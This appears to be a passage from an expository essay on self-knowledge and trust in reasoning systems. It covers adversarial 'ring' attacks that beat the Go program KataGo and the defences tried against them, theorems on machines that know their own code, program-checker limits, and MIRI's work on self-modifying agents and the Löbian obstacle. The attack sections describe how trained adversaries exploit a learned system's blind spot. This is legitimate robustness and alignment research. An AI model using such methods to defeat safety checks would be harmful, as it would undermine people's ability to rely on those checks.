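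They trained a new attacker against this protected version, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent, and that estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo made 4,096 search visits per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. Against the original KataGo with 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games.

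The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

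More search reduced the attacker's success but didn't eliminate it, probably because the network's ratings guide the search. If the network rates the ring as safe, the program rarely examines moves that capture it. A person can read every position in the search tree, but the mistake is in the ratings. KataGo's weights had been public for years and many players had used the program, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness until an opponent trained to look for weaknesses found it. The researchers only later located a few parts of the network that respond differently to rings.

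### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developer had the program play a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different version of the ring and won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined how far this kind of repair could go. They attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two defences. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Second, they replaced KataGo's network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that working from small neighbourhoods might explain why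 it misjudged large rings. The transformer version played at about the level of top humans.

| Defence | Wins for a newly trained attacker, at 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own extra training, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of ring. Another attacker made KataGo's December 2023 version give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Still, the defences made attacks harder. One attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but 4 percent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research group FAR.AI, reports a similar drop for an attack on the December 2023 version, from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing the two types of network made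 attacks much less successful, though Tseng and colleagues note that this design remained vulnerable.

People can tell a novice how to avoid losing a ring of stones, and the novice will cope with the variations, which look much alike to a human. KataGo has no way to use such advice. The rule against early passing worked because a programmer could state exactly when passing was safe, but KataGo had to learn to protect rings from more examples, and what it learned did not carry over to slightly different rings.

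This does not prove that KataGo fails because nobody can read it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, since a program has little reason to explore positions in its blind spot when its opponent has the same one. MYCIN gave bad advice about cholera for a comparable reason, as its rule writers had left out the knowledge it needed.

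## Machines that know their own code in mathematical logic

MYCIN and KataGo failed because their makers or their training had left something out, so neither case can settle whether self-knowledge itself has a drawback. Logicians have studied an idealised reasoner without such faults, one that draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows and asserts nothing false. They found that it can know exactly which program it is or know that everything it asserts is true, but not both. This result is the strongest formal argument for a necessary trade-off, although the reasoner does not lose reasoning power.

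### A machine as a list of sentences

Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, explains what such a machine is by imagining that we ask it to recite everything it knows. It might begin with "1 + 1 = 2", go on to "there are infinitely many primes", and later add "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". Logicians study only this list. The list may be endless, but some program must be able to print it, one sentence at a time. "The machine knows φ" means only that the sentence φ is on the list.

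The sentences come from Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, with the addition of an operator K for "I know". If φ is a sentence, Kφ is the sentence "I know φ". Stewart Shapiro, William Reinhardt and others developed this combination in the 1980s under the name of epistemic arithmetic. Besides the ordinary axioms for numbers, it has these:

- Kφ, whenever φ is a logical truth or an axiom of arithmetic.
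- If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ. The machine knows whatever follows from what it knows.
- If Kφ, then φ. The machine is sound.
- If Kφ, then KKφ. The machine knows what it knows.
- K applied to each of the axioms above.

The last axiom turns a sound machine into one that knows it is sound. A machine can be sound without knowing it. Alexander's simplest example is a machine with an empty list, which is sound because it asserts nothing false. A machine that lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic is also sound without knowing it. A machine that lists every sentence is unsound, even though its list includes "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ.

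No physical device could satisfy these axioms. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. He accepts the idealisation anyway, because he wants to test the claim that human minds surpass all machines, and that claim should be easiest to prove for an ideal mind.

### Why the machine cannot know both

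Number all possible programs, and let W(e) be the list that program number e prints. A machine knows its own code if there is a particular number e for which it knows every sentence of the form

Kφ if and only if φ is in W(e)

Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that a machine satisfying the axioms cannot know this about itself. Alexander gives a short version of the proof:

1. Gödel's diagonal construction supplies a sentence G, purely about numbers, for which arithmetic proves "G if and only if G is not in W(e)". The machine knows this because it knows arithmetic.
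2. The machine knows that it is program e, so it knows "KG if and only if G is in W(e)". Together with step 1, this gives "G if and only if not KG".
3. The machine knows that it is sound, so it knows "if KG, then G".
4. Suppose KG. Then G is true by step 3, and so KG is false by step 2. The supposition contradicts itself, so KG is false. By step 2, G is then true.
5. The machine knows every premise used so far, and it knows whatever follows from its knowledge. It therefore knows G. So KG is true, which contradicts step 4.

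Now suppose the machine is sound but doesn't know it. An outsider who knows that the machine is sound can still carry out steps 1 to 4 and conclude that G is true and missing from the machine's list. The machine cannot, because it lacks the premise in step 3. So no contradiction arises, and the machine never learns that G is true.

### Knowing that one is some program or other

A machine that knows it is sound is easy to build if it need not know that it is a machine. Alexander takes about a page to construct one that lists whatever follows from the axioms. Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know that some program prints its list, as long as it did not know which program.

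The conjecture depends on the order of two phrases, "the machine knows that" (K) and "there is a program e such that" (∃e). K∃e is a much weaker claim than ∃eK. Similarly, a detective may know that one of the guests stole a necklace without knowing which one.

| Claim about the machine | In symbols | Possible if it knows it is sound? | Possible if it does not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is some program | ∃e (I am program e) | Yes | Yes |
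| It knows that it is some program | K∃e (I am program e) | Yes | Yes |
| There is a program that it knows itself to be | ∃eK (I am program e) | No | Yes |

Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture in 2000, and the proof was hard. A machine that knows "whatever I know is true" has to apply this statement to all its knowledge, including the statement itself. According to *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2015), Carlson dealt with this circularity by replacing the single operator K with a series of operators for what the machine knows by successive stages. The stages are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. At each stage, the machine asserts the truth only of what it knew at earlier stages.

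Carlson then showed that at certain special stages, the machine already knows everything about earlier stages that it will know at the next special stage. This let him remove the labels and return to a single K. Alexander later used more elementary methods to prove a weaker version, in which the machine knows less about its own powers of deduction.

### Knowing exactly which program one is

*A machine that knows its own code*, by Alexander, instead gives up the machine's knowledge of its soundness, which makes the proof much easier. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) attributes most of the difficulty of Carlson's proof to the requirement that his machines know their own truthfulness without restriction.

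The main tool is the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Suppose a computable procedure turns the number of any program, n, into the number of another program, f(n). Under the theorem, programs n and f(n) compute the same function for at least one n. A programmer can therefore write code that uses its own full text. The instruction to print a phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, works on the same principle.

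Alexander's construction then goes as follows, leaving out some bookkeeping:

- For each number n, write down a set of axioms Σ(n). It contains arithmetic, the axioms of knowledge except soundness, and the statement "what I know is exactly what program n prints". It also contains K applied to each of these.
- A program can print everything that follows from Σ(n). Let f(n) be the number of that program.
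- For most n, the statement about program n is false. Program 7, say, may print nothing but even numbers.
- By Kleene's theorem, there is an n for which program n prints the same list as program f(n). For this n, the statement is true.

The resulting machine knows its own code and is right about it. It is also sound, because when Kφ is read as "φ follows from Σ(n)", every axiom in Σ(n) is true, and so is everything that follows from them. Anyone outside the machine can check this argument, but the machine can't prove its own soundness from its axioms.

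Its designer could not repair this by adding "if Kφ, then φ" to the axioms that the machine knows, either. There would still be a number n by Kleene's theorem, but the enlarged axioms are inconsistent whatever n is, by Reinhardt's argument, so the new machine would print every sentence.

Gödel seems to have foreseen both escapes. In a conversation that Koellner quotes, he considered a computer equivalent to human mathematical intuition. He thought it unlikely that one existed, but said that if it did, either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly.

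In *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, Aldini, Fano and Graziani find one statement for which a machine like Alexander's can know both its code and its reliability. The statement is about what the machine's program does when given its own number. They summarize the result as "If I know which universal TM I am, then I know my factivity", where TM stands for Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This summary is much broader than the result, which covers only that statement, and by Löb's theorem the machine must already know the statement.

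### Certifying another machine

The limit applies to a machine's knowledge of itself. Alexander also reports that, if machines are ranked so that no sequence of lower and lower ranks goes on forever, there is a family in which every machine knows the exact code of every member, including itself, and knows that all the machines ranked below it are sound. A higher-ranked machine can therefore know a lower-ranked machine's entire program and also know that everything that machine asserts is true.

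In a second family, each machine knows that it is sound, and knows the codes and the soundness of the machines ranked below it. It knows that it has a code, but not which code. Neither family can exist if the ranking allows an endless descent and the machines also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals.

Two machines cannot get round the limit by certifying each other. Suppose that A and B know both codes, that each knows the other to be sound, and that each knows the other can do basic arithmetic and logic. A can then reason about any sentence φ on its own list:

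- B can run A's program until φ appears, so B knows that A knows φ.
- B knows that A is sound, so B knows φ.
- B is sound, so φ is true.

A would now know both its own code and its own soundness, which Reinhardt proved impossible. Therefore, only higher machines can certify lower ones, and no machine in the family certifies the one at the top. A certificate is also only as reliable as the machine that issues it, since a machine that listed every sentence would certify anything.

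Even so, this makes the trade-off much less serious. A machine that knows its own code cannot prove its own soundness, but someone else can prove it.

### What follows for human minds

Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are more than machines, and he presented his case partly as a contest. His opponent, the Mechanist, offers a blueprint of a machine that is supposed to match the mind. Lucas finds a true sentence that the machine cannot prove, the Mechanist revises the blueprint, and Lucas finds a true sentence that the revised machine cannot prove.

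Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, replies that even if Lucas won every round, he would have defeated only the machines that a human opponent can design. There may be others too complicated for any human to design, and Lucas himself may be one of them. Benacerraf then rebuilds the argument more carefully. He derives a contradiction from three assumptions about some program and himself:

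- He can prove that the program does enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
- He can prove that everything the program proves is something he can prove too.
- The program proves everything that he can prove.

Lucas would reject the last assumption and conclude that the mind outdoes the program. Benacerraf points out that the contradiction shows only that the three assumptions can't all be true. The program might match Lucas perfectly but be so complex that he can't prove the first two assumptions about it. If he were given the program in a sealed box, he could watch its output for years without being able to write down its Gödel sentence, because he needs the program's text for that. Benacerraf concludes that if he himself is a machine, he may be unable to find out which one, and so unable to obey Socrates' command to know himself. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (1968) granted that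 the argument needed philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. He concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Koellner shows that a formal version of this claim is provable, but mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without knowing that it is sound. To rule this out, Penrose would have to be able to tell whether any given system is consistent. Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was.

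Reinhardt's and Carlson's theorems show that epistemic arithmetic is consistent with an ideal mathematician being a program, and even with the mathematician knowing this. So no argument from the same axioms, however clever, can prove that the mathematician is not a program. Gödel claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He believed the former, but did not think he could prove it.

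Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, argues that self-reflection can never cover all of one's reasoning. A mathematician can examine part of her own reasoning, see that certain axioms capture it, and infer that those axioms are consistent. That inference is also mathematical reasoning, but the axioms do not capture it. He infers that if a program does reproduce all human mathematics, people can never fully grasp how it works. More time or memory would not help, he stresses, because the limit follows from Gödel's theorem.

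That conclusion depends on what it means to grasp a program. For Gaifman, it means understanding the program well enough to see that it is correct, as people see that the axioms of arithmetic are true of the whole numbers. Alexander's machine lacks this insight into itself, but it knows every line of its program and knows that the program is its own. The mathematics therefore allows a reasoner to have a perfect description of itself, but not to also prove from that description that its program never errs.

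### Evidence instead of proof

These limits concern mathematical proof, and people know many things they can't prove. Gaifman imagines a program of millions of instructions that has proved every major theorem and never made a mistake that anyone could find. People might reasonably believe that the program was consistent, just as they might believe it on the authority of some superior being. These beliefs wouldn't conflict with the theorem because they wouldn't come from mathematical reasoning. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, applies this to self-knowledge, arguing that a person who could never prove that she was program e might still have very good inductive evidence of it.

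According to Hensel and Miłkowski (2014), in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, Hilary Putnam tried in *Reflexive reflections* (1985) to extend Gödel's limit from mathematical proof to every justified method of reasoning. If he was right, nobody could be justified even in believing that a complete description of human reasoning was consistent. His argument uses a variant of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") with justification in place of truth.

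The argument works only if arithmetic can express "justified" as it can express "provable". Hensel and Miłkowski report that the philosopher Jeff Buechner tried several ways of doing this and found none that preserved Putnam's conclusion. Buechner also objects to Putnam's stronger claim, made in 1988, that Gödel's limit applies to all our methods of inquiry. He argues that if nobody can establish that those methods are consistent, nobody has reason to trust the ones Putnam used in his proof. This objection seems too strong, because mathematicians trust proofs in arithmetic even though arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

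In *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, Buechner (2020) borrows from the logician Georg Kreisel the idea of supporting a system's soundness with evidence, though Kreisel himself had doubts about it. Nobody has much experience of establishing soundness by statistics, so nobody knows which statistical principles to use. The principles would also have to show that the whole system is sound, not only the part that people have tried. KataGo, for example, had years of excellent results before the ring attack exposed a weakness.

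### Reasoners that make mistakes

The idealised machine never errs, but Reinhardt's argument does not require this, so the trade-off also applies to reasoners that make mistakes, as people and computer programs often do. Suppose that a reasoner believes that all its beliefs are true, even if some are not, correctly believes that it is program e, and accepts whatever follows logically from its beliefs. It will reach step 4 and believe both G and "G is not in W(e)". But G is now one of its beliefs, so program e does print G. The reasoner can confirm this by running the program, and it then believes a contradiction.

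Being finite gives a reasoner only a little protection. A real reasoner stops thinking after a while and might never come across G, but the argument is short, and a reasoner that has its own program has all it needs to write G down. Putnam's 1995 reply to Penrose relies on a more serious limit, that a program matching the human mind could be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. This explains why people might not know their own program, but it doesn't apply to a machine that can read its code quickly.

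A reasoner that believes it is sometimes wrong fares much better. It lacks the premise in step 3, so it can know its own code, and it can even believe that it is right nearly all the time. Real systems do make mistakes, so for them the theorem rules out only confidence that they shouldn't have.

### The knower paradox

A deeper objection is that the contradiction may come from the concept of knowledge and have little to do with machines. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, discusses the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague studied in 1960. Reinhardt's proof uses the machine's code to construct a sentence G equivalent to "I do not know G". But if "know" is a predicate that applies to the code numbers of sentences, as "provable" is in Gödel's proof, the diagonal construction produces such a sentence without the machine's code.

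The rest of the argument is the same as before. If I know G, then G is true, and so I don't know it. Therefore I don't know G, which makes G true. I have now proved G from premises that I seem to know, so I should know G, but I have also proved that I don't. The argument doesn't assume that I am a machine or that I know anything about how I think.

Epistemic arithmetic avoids the paradox by treating K as an operator. K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, and never to a code number, so the diagonal construction cannot be applied to it. A machine that learns its own code loses this protection, because "is in W(e)" is a predicate of code numbers and the machine knows that it applies to exactly the sentences that K applies to. The machine can then, in effect, state the paradox about itself.

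Schwarz concludes that the ordinary concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent. They cause no trouble in most conversations, but he thinks no serious philosophical argument should depend on them. Benacerraf raises a similar worry in an appendix to his paper, where he derives a contradiction from little more than the principle that whatever he can prove is true. He admits that this casts doubt on his own results.

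A commenter on Schwarz's post suspects that the paradox comes from truth rather than knowledge. If "I know φ" is replaced with "φ is true and the sky is blue", much the same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that the sky is not blue. Schwarz agrees that paradoxes about knowledge are not very surprising, since knowledge implies truth, and he offers a version about belief that does not assume the beliefs are true. If a program could print all of someone's mathematical beliefs, and these are consistent with arithmetic, then they cannot include the statement that no contradiction follows from them. The commenter finds a gap between this result and the claim that people can't consistently believe their mathematical beliefs to be consistent, and Schwarz accepts the criticism.

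These doubts weaken the inference from the theorems of Reinhardt, Carlson and Alexander to conclusions about what a person, or anything else that thinks, can know about itself. They do not affect the theorems themselves, which are about lists of sentences and the programs that print them.

### Self-knowledge costs no theorems

These results do not imply that a machine would prove more if it did not know its own code. Gödel's theorem limits every consistent machine with enough arithmetic, whether or not the machine has a description of itself. Given an opaque machine that asserts only truths about numbers, Alexander's construction can also produce a sound machine that proves everything the opaque one proves and knows its own code. This only requires adding the opaque machine's assertions to the axioms in Σ(n). The construction still works because the added axioms are true and a program can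 still print everything that follows from the full set.

A machine gains no theorems about numbers merely by knowing that it is sound, meaning that everything it knows is true. As Aldini and colleagues note, epistemic arithmetic is a conservative extension of Peano arithmetic, so it proves nothing new about numbers alone. If the machine also knows that it is program e, it could conclude that e never prints a contradiction, which is a new fact about numbers.

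An outsider who knows both can draw that conclusion and add it as an axiom, producing a stronger machine that is still sound. The stronger machine cannot prove its own consistency, so the outsider can repeat the step. Koellner describes a natural sequence of this kind. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves Peano arithmetic consistent, and third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic.

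Alexander's machine isn't brittle either. Everything it outputs is true, but it outputs neither G nor the negation of G. Anyone who has the machine's code can write G down in advance.

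## Program checkers and self-modifying agents that must be trusted

Alexander's machine only lists what it knows, so it loses nothing by being unable to prove its own soundness. Other reasoners are useful only if somebody trusts them. People trust a program checker when they run code it has approved, and an agent that replaces itself with an improved version has to trust that version's reasoning. These reasoners do lose something because of the logical limits. There is a program that the checker cannot approve even though its users can prove it safe, and an agent that demands proof cannot approve an exact copy of itself.

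### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan consider any system that receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. If it makes random choices, it must have no chance at all of giving one.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate. They may rely on a proof, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
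- A *human-level reasoner* has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

Their theorem is that no system can combine accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning. Accuracy and trust alone are easy to combine, since a system that always abstains is accurate and anyone can safely trust it. The definition of human-level reasoning is oddly lenient. A coin toss satisfies it for yes-or-no questions, because a toss always has some chance of being right, so only the accuracy requirement rules out guessing.

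### A program that the checker cannot approve

In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the checker on its own code and then makes the verdict false. This works only if the checker always finishes and always gives the same verdict. If the checker ran forever, so would the program, and nobody could prove that the program halts. For the general theorem, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that reads a *trace*, a step-by-step record of a possible run, and never runs the checker itself.

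Call the checker A, and call a program well-behaved if it halts on every input. The "Gödel program" takes a program P and a supposed trace T as its input, and does the following:

1. Check whether T is a valid record of A examining P. If not, stop.
2. Look up the verdict at the end of T. If it is anything other than "well-behaved", stop.
3. If the verdict is "well-behaved", run P with P and T as its input. Output the word "Not" followed by whatever P outputs.

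If A is accurate, the Gödel program always halts. Steps 1 and 2 only examine a finite record. Step 3 runs another program, P, but only if A has approved it, and an accurate A approves only programs that halt.

If A approved the Gödel program itself, there would be a valid trace of that approval. Given its own code and this trace, the Gödel program would pass the first two steps, then run itself on the same input in step 3, and repeat this forever. A's approval would therefore be wrong, so an accurate A never approves the Gödel program. This holds even if A makes random choices, because a one-in-a-billion chance of approval would still mean that such a trace exists.

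The users assume that A is accurate, so they can follow the argument about the three steps and conclude that the Gödel program is well-behaved. If A also assumed its own accuracy and followed the same argument, it would approve the program, and that approval would make A inaccurate.

A designer could add this one program to a list of approved programs. The resulting checker, A′, handles the old Gödel program correctly, but it has a Gödel program of its own, built from the traces of A′.

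### Plans, graphs and probabilities

The same difficulty appears in problems that do not look like program checking, such as planning, where a system must find moves that lead from a starting state to a goal or show that none exist. Panigrahy and Sharan turn the run of a program into a planning puzzle, where each move is one step of the program and the goal is for it to halt. Any accurate and trusted planner abstains on some puzzle that its users can prove unsolvable.

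Their result on graphs is more concrete because everything in it is finite. The task is to decide whether a path leads from one point of a network to another, and the points can again be the states of a program. This program asks the checker A whether it will still be running after T steps. If A answers that it will, the program halts at once; otherwise it never halts. Any answer given more than a few steps before the limit would therefore be false, so A must abstain unless it works for almost T steps. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running after T steps, because it could halt by then only if A had wrongly said that it wouldn't, and A is never wrong. If T is a trillion, the person finishes in a minute, while A would need about as many steps as running the program itself.

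Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the theorem to other facts about what a program does, such as whether it ever enters a state defined as harmful. For this they assume that A always finishes and that running A does not itself cause the harm.

The problem remains even if the checker, A, is allowed to be unsure. A's chance of answering "halts" must then be within 0.25 of the program's real chance of halting, unless A always abstains. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs A repeatedly to estimate how likely A is to give a certain answer. This program provably halts with a probability of at least 99 percent, yet A always abstains on it. But this result requires A to be calibrated on every program. Weather forecasters meet a looser standard if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which they predicted a 70 percent chance. A checker could meet that standard and still be badly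 wrong about one contrived program.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to any program A, whether it is a list of rules or a large language model. Building the Gödel program requires copying A's code into it, but not understanding that code, so the construction would still work if A's makers scrambled the code until no person could follow it. This limit therefore applies to a checker whether or not people can understand how it works.

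The definitions are so strict that few real systems meet them. Most language models choose their words partly at random and give almost any text some small probability, so they could give a false verdict. This makes them inaccurate by definition, so the main theorem does not limit what they can solve. A better example is a program that approves code only after finding a formal proof that the code halts. If its rules of proof are sound, it is accurate, and people have good reason to trust it. It will miss its own Gödel program, but most users will never notice this gap.

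Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that a general-purpose system could plausibly face problems that refer to the system itself.

### An agent that must approve its successor

An agent that can rewrite itself faces such problems routinely. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, studied them under the name of Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that an author cannot predict exactly what a character smarter than the author would do. Likewise, an agent that builds a smarter successor has to judge the successor's reasoning in general, without knowing its particular conclusions. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, presents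 Vingean reflection as part of keeping an AI system aligned with human interests as it improves itself.

A related term is *tiling*, in which an agent approves successors like itself and so repeats like a tile. *Seeking Collaborators*, a post by the researcher Abram Demski, treats tiling as a case of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

*Working through a small tiling result* uses a toy example in which a program X is either offered chocolate or shown the code of another program, Y, and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. A program is *good* if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors it could start. The designer wants X to be good and to accept a broad range of successors.

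An obvious design has X take the chocolate and accept Y only if it finds a proof, in some formal theory F, that Y is good. A person who believes that F proves only truths can see that X is good. But X will not accept an exact copy of itself. The copy accepts whatever programs F proves to be good, so X would first have to establish this for every program Y:

if F proves that Y is good, then Y is good

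### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem prevents this, because a theory F with enough arithmetic proves "if F proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. A short proof relies on Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves φ, then φ".
2. Let F′ be F with "not φ" as an extra axiom. F′ can then prove "F does not prove φ", since φ would otherwise be true.
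3. If F′ were inconsistent, "not φ" would contradict the rest of F, so F would prove φ. F′ can carry out this reasoning too. Together with step 2, it gives F′ a proof of its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, F′ is therefore inconsistent. So F proves φ.

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. F proves that Y is not good. If F also proved "if F proves that Y is good, then Y is good", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that Y is good, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove the general statement, and X rejects its copy.

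Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only after proving that the action serves its goal, and one possible action is to build another agent that works the same way. If the first agent could predict each of the second one's actions, it could check them one at a time, but it would then gain little from building a smarter successor.

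*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more cautious agent. It has a fallback, which can be as simple as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component may suggest an action but must supply a proof that the expected result is at least as good as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is missing or invalid. Its designers can see that it should never do worse than the fallback. The agent cannot apply their reasoning to a successor with the same design, because that reasoning assumes that whatever the agent's theory proves is true.

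If the designers give the agent an axiom stating that whatever its successor proves is true, and both use the same theory, that theory is inconsistent. The agent could then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so it would accept any suggestion.

### Putting off the button forever

Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the problem informally, with what they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so the button never gets pressed.

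An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot trust its future self in this way. It finds no proof that waiting is safe, so it falls back on pressing the button. The obstacle that protects the agent here also stops it from approving harmless changes, so a remedy has to let it approve those changes without removing the protection.

### Remedies and what they give up

One remedy in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper gives each successor a slightly weaker theory. The sequence of theories starts with ZFC as T₀, and each further theory Tₙ₊₁ adds the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this. Alexander's family of knowing machines has the same structure,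 with each machine vouching for those ranked below it.

Fallenstein and Soares report a more promising result from earlier work by Fallenstein. There is an endless sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next one can be trusted, so an agent can keep rewriting itself without running out of theories to adopt. This trust covers only statements of the form "for every number, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time t, for every t" has this form, because if it were false, it would fail at some definite time. "The button will be pressed eventually" does not, because however long the button has gone unpressed, it could still be pressed later.

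This restriction still allows the agent to compare a new plan with the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares give the agent a reward at each time step and make later rewards count for less and less, so that the total stays finite. They can then restate the comparison in the permitted form. At every cut-off time, what the new plan has earned so far plus the most it could still earn must be at least as large as the fallback's total at every time. An agent that put off the button forever would break this condition once the remaining rewards had become small enough.

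A different remedy, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call parametric polymorphism, lets the successor keep the same theory as the agent. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, the agent proves that its plan is safe for κ steps, but it trusts a successor's proof only for κ − 1 steps. Since nothing fixes the value of κ, the successor can start again with the same rules. The agent never gets a proof that it will be safe forever, but someone outside it who knows that the rules are sound for every value of κ can conclude that it will be.

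Other attempts have failed because of the paradox. *Vingean Reflection*, an online overview of open problems, reports that a scheme called Marcello's Waterfall lets an agent trust itself but that the agent then puts off its goal forever. According to the overview, parametric polymorphism and a modified version of the scheme, called the Consistency Waterfall, avoid this. Using probabilities might also avoid it, although Fallenstein and Soares note that one probabilistic scheme led to almost the same procrastination.

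In the chocolate example, X can approve its copy if the definition of "good" is changed. *Working through a small tiling result* defines a program as good if it takes the chocolate and F proves that each successor it accepts is good in this same sense. X accepts only successors with such proofs, so approving its copy becomes almost trivial. The result is weaker than before, because X has proved only that there will be a proof about each successor, and getting from that proof to the chocolate requires the soundness of F. The change is also fragile, because X still rejects a harmless program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of its goodness exists.

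*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* questions whether the agent needs a theorem at all. On this view, an agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, even though it can't prove this, and it can extend that belief to proofs from any other agent that uses the same logic. This justifies a successor that acts only on what the logic proves. But the original agent also acts on the unproved belief, and a successor that did the same would rely on more than the belief covers. So the agent can approve a successor slightly weaker than itself, as in the first step of the descending theories.

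Engineers can also avoid the problem by keeping the checker fixed. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes letting a program modify itself only if each change comes with a proof that a small trusted component checks. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* similarly prefers research that assumes some "fixed meta level", beneath which an AI system could still become very powerful. With a fixed checker, the system never has to certify its own checker, but it can't replace the checker with a better one, and people have to vouch for the checker themselves.

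### Does it help not to know one's own rules?

An agent can still face the obstacle even if it doesn't know its own rules and so can't recognise a copy of itself. Suppose that program e prints exactly the statements that the agent can prove, but the agent doesn't know this. The agent is offered a successor that will act on whatever e prints. To approve the successor in general, the agent has to prove "if e prints φ, then φ" for every statement φ.

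As in Reinhardt's argument about knowing machines, some sentence G amounts to "e does not print G", and an agent that can prove e trustworthy can also prove G. But e prints everything the agent proves, so it prints G, and the agent can discover this by running e, which makes its theory inconsistent. A consistent agent therefore cannot approve the successor, even if it doesn't recognise e as its own program and doesn't notice why approval is impossible.

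Carlson showed that a machine can know that everything it knows is true if it doesn't know which program it is. This self-trust doesn't help the machine choose a successor, because any candidate is a particular program. The machine could extend its self-trust to that program only by recognising the program as its own, and it would then contradict itself.

An agent that knows its own rules has a small advantage. It can work out in advance that it could prove a successor with the same theory sound only if that theory were inconsistent. It can't prove that the theory is consistent, but it has a good reason to stop searching for the proof and choose a successor with a weaker theory or a fixed checker. An agent without that knowledge may keep searching for a proof that, if its theory is consistent, it will never find. Either agent can avoid this problem by no longer requiring a proof.

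## Learning rules written out in full

A reasoner that does not require proof can learn from what it observes, and mathematicians have devised learning rules that fit on a page. Because anyone can read these rules in full, they are a direct test of whether a readable procedure has to be weak.

### A sequence that defeats any rule

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to calculate how strongly a set of observations supports a prediction. Putnam argued in 1963 that no calculation of this kind could be good enough. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the argument for a learner that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each bit before it appears. Putnam wanted two things from such a learner:

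- If some program generates the sequence, the learner should eventually give every next bit a probability above 0.5.
- A computer should be able to calculate the learner's probabilities.

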